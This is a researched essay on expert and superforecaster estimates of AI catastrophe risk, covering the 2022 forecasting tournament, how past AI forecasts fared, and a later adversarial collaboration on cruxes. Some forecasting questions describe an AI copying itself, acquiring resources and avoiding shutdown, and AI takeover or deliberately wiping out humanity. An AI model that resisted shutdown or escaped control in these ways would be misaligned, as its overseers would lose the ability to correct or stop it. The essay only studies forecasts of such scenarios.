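The remaining disagreement can change practical conclusions. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger of biological catastrophes and treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available. His results depend heavily on which group's figures he uses.

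Some participants blamed the quality of the debate. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought the effort at persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions", according to an account quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled having a dozen teammates, most with anonymous usernames, and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing. Sometimes an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, a superforecaster would dismiss them as one man's opinion, and the discussion would stop there.

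But participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and Karger believes that no earlier study of these risks had engaged experts and superforecasters as much. He adds that critics can always say people should have spent longer. FRI later tested this explanation by having a smaller group discuss only AI. Weak debate could explain only why people did not change their minds, since the groups were already far apart before they met.

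How FRI recruited its experts might explain part of that initial gap. It advertised through professional networks and chose from about 500 applicants, so the experts were not a random sample of any profession. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about human extinction is common in that movement. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though he saw only a fraction of the participants.

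Selection also worked in the other direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who joined may have been more worried than their peers. The experts' figures also resemble those from a much broader sample. AI researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes, a wider category than extinction. This suggests that FRI's recruitment did not greatly inflate the experts' median, unless the survey attracted worried people in the same way.

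Drop-out makes it harder to tell how much people changed their minds. According to a comment on FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, against 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. The tournament would instead have understated how much debate can change experts' estimates if the most open-minded ones left. Karger accepts that drop-out was a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but he thinks it had little effect on the final estimates because those who stayed barely changed theirs. He also believes that those who left would not have changed theirs much, but this can't be checked.

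Superforecasters may be too ready to assume that things will stay much as they are. They earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and over such short periods that assumption is often right. McCluskey reports that many of them suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Others noted that the internet had raised economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. These outside-view arguments are reasonable if AI resembles earlier technologies, but the experts disputed that it does. The superforecasters did expect advanced AI by 2060, so if they underestimated change, they mainly underestimated AI's effects on society rather than its abilities.

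The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made rapid progress in AI much harder to dismiss. FRI questioned a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, and most had not changed their minds.

Participants could gain nothing by being right about extinction, but Alexander doubts that this lowered their estimates much, because most of the money was for other things and the probabilities were so low. If humanity survived to 2100, the Brier scores for forecasts of 3% and 0.38% would differ by less than a thousandth of a point, which supports his second reason. A forecaster would be unlikely to lower an estimate for such a small advantage. The lack of a reward also applied to both groups, so it cannot by itself explain why they disagreed.

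Karger and colleagues favour another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the believers had good reasons for their forecasts. Someone who thinks the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet should expect the risk to be low for a few years and high in the decades after that.

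### Estimates from the public

FRI also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts', and 5% for extinction from any cause. Karger initially thought that FRI might have learned as much by asking random people on the internet.

FRI then asked these people the same questions again, but had them answer in odds ("1 in x") instead of percentages and showed them the probabilities of eight to ten other events, including some very unlikely ones. The median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite this experiment in their survey of AI researchers.

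The new figures are not necessarily better. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thinks they may have had no idea how to handle such small numbers, or may have wanted to say that the risk was very low. A percentage scale could instead lead people to give figures that are too high, because most people use percentages for things like elections and rain, where the answer is rarely below 1%. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

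Examples can help when the true figure is known. Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000; the correct answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning, whereas people have no such basis for comparing AI with lightning.

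When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in both groups, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be as large as the disagreement between the two groups. A tenfold reduction, tens of thousands of times smaller than the public's, would lower the experts' median from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

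### Did the background material anchor the experts?

Before answering, participants received reading material on AI risk that listed seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Some readers have argued that this list anchored the experts, whose median started at 6% and ended at 3%. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, people's estimates moved towards a number that they could see was random, so figures from apparent authorities might well have the same effect.

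However, the superforecasters read the same list, on which 5% appeared four times, and their first median was 0.5%. Anchoring can explain the gap between the groups only if experts are much more susceptible to it, which nobody tested. The experts' answers were also widely spread rather than clustered around 5%, and their median was further from 5% at the end of the tournament than at the start.

The experts could also have arrived at a figure near 5% without this list. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in three AI Impacts surveys without being shown such reading material. Many of the tournament's experts had probably seen the listed estimates before, and some of those estimates came from people much like them. The list and the experts' answers may be similar because both reflect opinion in the same circles.

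Anchoring may also have lowered some answers. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw Ord's estimate of 10% as the pessimists' position and did not want to go above it. The list may therefore have influenced individuals without shifting the median in any clear direction. The tournament had no randomly chosen group that made forecasts without seeing the list, so its effect cannot be measured.

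### What good metapredictions show

In both groups, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, but it was 3% among the fifth who were best at predicting others' answers. Among the superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% overall and 0.088% in the top fifth.

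If people who understand others' views also forecast events more accurately, this is a reason to believe the lower estimates. FRI has some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts about events decades away.

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Many superforecasters have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, and this familiarity, which has nothing to do with AI, may explain part of their advantage.

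People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce the pattern even among people with equally good judgement. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 0.38%. A participant who believes 20% and guesses that superforecasters will say 10% misses by almost ten percentage points, while one who believes 0.01% and guesses that they will also say 0.01% misses by less than half a point. Scoring guesses by ratio instead of difference would make the penalties more equal, but a worried participant would still start further from a group whose answers were mostly low. This explanation fits the finding that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

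People can be good at predicting others' opinions without knowing whether those opinions are right. For example, if a town wrongly believes that its bridge is safe, an engineer who has found a crack may be worse than the mayor at predicting what the neighbours will say. Accuracy on questions with known answers would be better evidence about whom to trust, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

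## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

People have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive since the 1950s, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Since 2022, forecasters have also given probabilities for narrower milestones, such as test scores in mathematics, that could be checked within a few years. On the whole, they have underestimated what AI systems can do, though some of their forecasts greatly overestimated it. It is less clear how much this record should change estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

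### Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range and the median if the source was a group of experts. This required some judgement, since "within thirty years" becomes 15 years if read as a range and 30 if read as a deadline.

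The predictions often differed by fifty years, but many put AI about the same number of years after the time of writing. Of the 62 predictions the paper labels expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). A common explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but long enough that the researcher will probably have retired before the forecast can be proved wrong.

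The database also contained 15 predictions that had already failed, and these showed a similar cluster. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was a bad sign for the newer predictions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because long forecasts had little chance of appearing among the failures. For example, a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its target date was less than 42 years away.

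They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that motivated reasoning leads people to expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, about the share one would expect if the dates were spread evenly over half a century.

The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts explained the mistake in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had read as "expert" recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and marked predictions based on an expert's unexplained intuition. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were counted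 as both experts and non-experts.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were at least 75 years ahead. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the people working on general intelligence expected it soonest. Each group had few predictions, and most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the data could not show which group was more accurate.

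The paper also argues, independently of the spreadsheet, that forecasts of human-level AI are likely to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI do neither. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can often estimate how long hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved", but a mathematician and an AI model proved it 14 years later.

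### The tournament's AI questions

The 2022 tournament is a fairer test because participants gave probabilities for specific outcomes in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how they did on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these were about how AI would perform on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school pupils). AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

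The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The Brier scores treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event, so a 50% forecast would score 0.25.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
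| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have scored much better with a forecast of 50%. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%, so their penalties are (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. These scores are close because both groups thought gold very unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the result favours the experts by that ratio.

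Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this wrongly treats the questions as unrelated. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which affected every question. The four results together are therefore stronger evidence than one result alone, but far weaker than 65 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such advantage. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic on the questions about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts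 of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

In these examples, the specialists expected more from their own field's technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI only because they were more optimistic, so the AI results don't prove that people who know a technology well are better at predicting it.

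Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules work well for both. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Expertise and practice still helped, since educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

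Neither extending a trend nor predicting no change helps estimate the risk of human extinction. There is no trend to extend, and a forecaster who predicts no change will give extinction a probability of zero. That forecast will score perfectly whenever anyone can check it, whatever the actual risk.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed forecasters about AI and biological weapons, and they have been wrong in both directions. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in complex laboratory procedures. Most respondents thought this would happen after 2030,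 but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each on questions from their specialty.

This mistake affected estimates of risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, but at 1.5% if AI could match the top team on the test. An expert who gave both estimates should have raised the first about fivefold after learning about o3.

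The second set of forecasts was about whether AI would help people do the physical work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had expected.

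| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no statistically significant difference. The virologists, who know this work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Because the groups were small, Parry and colleagues consider the size of the differences between them somewhat noisy, but the ranking robust.

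A model can help troubleshoot a failing experiment without making a beginner competent in the lab, so the two results are compatible, though one is a reason to raise a risk estimate and the other a reason to lower it. After learning about the trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is small given how badly the forecasters had overestimated the models' help, but the trial covered only models from mid-2025 and tasks short of making a dangerous virus.

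### A 60% forecast and an early proof

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts about AI. One early question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one by then. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians of 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030.

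Experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. Those with low estimates often took an outside view, pointing out that solving one problem in 25 years is slow progress. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Those with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

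AI solved two of the problems in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Up to 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI had assigned them all six open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed, but his predicted date was only about two months too early.

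The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed it the next day.

These proofs are weak evidence about whether 60% was the right figure for 2040. If the question resolves as yes, a forecast of 60% will have a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for 90% and 0.49 for 30% (lower is better). A yes is only 1.5 times as likely if the right figure was 90% as it is if the right figure was 60%.

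The date is more informative. The median expert thought a solution by 2040 was more likely than not, but gave only a 10% chance of one by 2027. AI then solved two problems within 15 months of the survey. This early date favours a forecast of 50% for 2027 over the median expert's 10% by 5 to 1. That is fair evidence, though not proof, that the panel underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics.

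LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which the institute's rules allow only after at least two years have passed since publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed this, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. No proof from 2026 can meet the two-year rule by the end of 2027, so his 2% will score almost perfectly for that date, and the median expert's 10% will also score well. Someone who had predicted the events of 2026 exactly but had not read the rules would score badly.

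Recognition by 2030 is not certain either. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to accept the one earlier solution. It has said that mathematicians must understand the Riemann proof, even after a computer has checked it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Precise rules make a forecast possible to score, but in this case they also made the outcome depend partly on how quickly a committee acts.

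### Too slow and too fast

LEAP's other early results also suggest that its experts were too cautious. In late 2025, the panel's median forecast for the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The test was small, however. According to a reader's comment there, the section had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

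In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of a measure by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred with over seven months left.

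But results like these exaggerate the experts' caution, because a forecast that AI will reach some level in 2030 can be proved too slow at any time before then, but can't be proved too fast until 2030 arrives. The first LEAP forecasts to fail will therefore mostly be underestimates of AI progress, even if the panel has no bias. The tournament's 38 questions have less of this problem because most had reached a fixed date, so they are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI.

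Some predicted dates for AI milestones have already proved too early. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. As that year ended, the best model could solve only a third of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. A LEAP panellist quoted by Murphy and colleagues said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted AI would do 90% of American coding within six months, and called the prediction "a fantastic dud". The deadlines for several other predictions by company leaders have not yet passed. Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

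In this record, AI has progressed faster than panels of experts expected and slower than the boldest company leaders predicted. Someone forecasting a narrow technical milestone could reasonably move the panel's median date somewhat earlier, but the same adjustment would have made forecasts of the laboratory trial less accurate.

### From capability to catastrophe

Underestimating AI's abilities is some evidence that a person also underestimated its dangers, but it doesn't prove it. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe by a given date is the chance that someone builds a system capable of causing one by then, multiplied by the chance that such a system, if built, causes one by that date.

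Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that dangerously capable AI will exist by 2050, and a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe by that date. The combined estimate is 2%. If rapid progress convinces the forecaster that such AI is certain to exist by 2050, the combined estimate rises to 5%. It can go higher only if the forecaster also raises the 5% figure, and an AI earning a gold medal in mathematics gives little reason to do that.

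Speed plausibly raises the second number too, because it leaves less time to make AI safe and more years in which something could go wrong. This matters most to people who think safety depends on slow, careful research. But rapid progress without a catastrophe should slightly reassure anyone who thought in 2022 that AI able to win Olympiad gold would be extremely dangerous. It gives no reassurance to people who expect the danger to come from much more capable systems.

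In the tournament's follow-up survey, superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose about fourfold when they assumed that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who accept that they underestimated the pace of AI progress might raise their estimates by a roughly similar factor, which would still leave them well below the AI experts'. The rest of the disagreement is about what capable AI would do, which the scored questions did not test.

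The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Skill on short-run questions could still matter, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone who misjudges the price of hydrogen may still understand language models. But dismissing the superforecasters' 0.38% because they missed the Olympiad result, or trusting it because of their record on elections and wars, assumes a link that the data do not show.

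Forecasters tended to underestimate how well AI systems would do on tests taken on a computer, and to overestimate changes that required factories, equipment or manual skill. This pattern may be more useful than the overall scores. If it holds generally, surprisingly high test scores should raise estimates of AI ability more than estimates of physical harm. But the pattern comes from only a handful of cases, two of which concern climate technology. The laboratory trial also relied on novices, and an AI system that could hire skilled people or direct robots would not depend on them.

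More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1 on how fast AI progresses, but it would not settle which group was right about extinction.

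## Sceptics and concerned experts search for the source of their disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out why. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It dealt only with AI, unlike the 2022 tournament, where debate had barely changed either side's views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

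Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of this group. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

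After eight weeks of online argument and about 35 moderated video calls, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a closing survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, at least among these participants. Disagreements also persist in fields other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said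 they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to measure a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would resolve by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated the probability of a yes answer and the probability of catastrophe given that answer. The probability of catastrophe given a no can be calculated from these and the participant's overall estimate, which must equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer.

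Take Alice, an invented forecaster whom Rosenberg and colleagues use as an example. She gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate after a no must then be

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157, or 15.7%.

Her estimate would rise by 8 points with a probability of 35%, or fall by 4.3 points with a probability of 65%. The average size of the change would be 5.6 points, but the expected net change is about zero because the rise and fall cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

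The institute calls its version of this measure the "value of information". It uses logarithms, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, Alice's question is worth about 2% as much as an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen. In percentage points, it would be worth 17.5% as much, since the oracle would move her estimate by 32 points on average. The percentages in the results are therefore small partly because the scale is logarithmic.

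A second measure is how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. "Blake", a sceptic at 0.2%, and "Yael", a concerned participant at 22.9%, were 22.7 percentage points apart. Their question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

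| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The institute combines their two forecasts of a yes into a single probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is one point less than before.

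Yael should not expect the gap to narrow, because she should expect her estimate, on average, to stay where it is. The expected narrowing comes from Blake, who is more confident than she is that the answer will be no, which would reassure her. If two people think a yes is equally likely, they cannot expect the answer to shrink the gap between them in percentage points, however much it moves each of them. A good crux must therefore be something they already disagree about. Suppose one person puts extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but only because they give 1% and 44% chances to explosive economic growth by 2030, which both think would very probably be fatal. Seeing whether that growth happens by 2030 would almost end their dispute.

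### What the best questions explained

No question came close to that. The best one the project found, the METR question, would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting two slightly different wordings together.

A yes answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a yes only 1% likely. The concerned group put the chance at 25%, though its members disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some would take it as a sign that dangerous AI was close, while others would be glad that testers had caught the problem in time. Most of the expected convergence between the groups comes from a no answer, which would lower the median concerned estimate from 25% to about 23%.

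Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) halved their own estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. The sceptics would respond most if superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable, but it means that the two groups trust different people to provide that sign.

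Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group, and neither did a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, including any of the open Millennium Prize problems. AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, which favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. But neither group had expected such a result to change its view of catastrophe much.

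Events before 2030 might still settle the disagreement despite the low scores, because participants judged each question separately and several surprises together might change their forecasts much more. Their conditional forecasts were also unstable, which makes them a weak basis for ranking cruxes. The concerned group spent ten minutes on a scenario in which AI causes two disasters of increasing size by 2030, and their median estimate of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%, above their starting point. After about an hour's thought, it fell to 17%, below their starting point.

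### What test results would and would not settle

A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute separated the speed of AI progress from its effects on the world, which the METR question had combined. Eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress by "effective compute", the extra computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. A tripling meant as large a relative increase in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

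The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This result would therefore remove most of the disagreement about speed, almost entirely by raising the superforecasters' estimates. Success on day-long tasks would not have the same effect, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

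The forecasters also considered four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming that progress tripled, or even increased tenfold, raised both groups' estimates by similar ratios and did not close the gap between them. Superforecasters cited physical obstacles and human intervention.

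Part of this gap may come from differences in interpretation. The working paper *Why They Disagree*, which analyses arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. In the pilot, the experts generally took a tripling to imply that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split, so the two groups were sometimes imagining different worlds. The pilot had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily shift in a larger study. But they are consistent with the tournament, in which the groups disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its effects.

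### Agreement over a thousand years

The participants in the 2023 project also forecast a wider set of outcomes over a much longer period. A "severe outcome" in the table means that AI causes human extinction, halves the population or pushes people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
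| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe outcome at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

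The sceptics expected very capable AI systems this century and thought it fairly likely that things would eventually go badly. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of mass death called for the same policy. But they expected a long delay between AI that can do most mental work and AI that runs the world. They thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

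The similar totals of 30% and 40% make the groups look closer than they are, because they include outcomes much milder than extinction. The median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 was still 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, either. But the totals do show that much of the dispute is about speed. If the danger is mostly centuries away, people have far longer to learn how to control AI.

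Answers also depend on the definition of catastrophe. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project expected most AI takeovers to leave many people alive and the economy booming, and estimated that the project's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that AI might cause. Someone with that view could give a low answer to the project's main question and still have a high p(doom).

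### Two ideas of what normally happens

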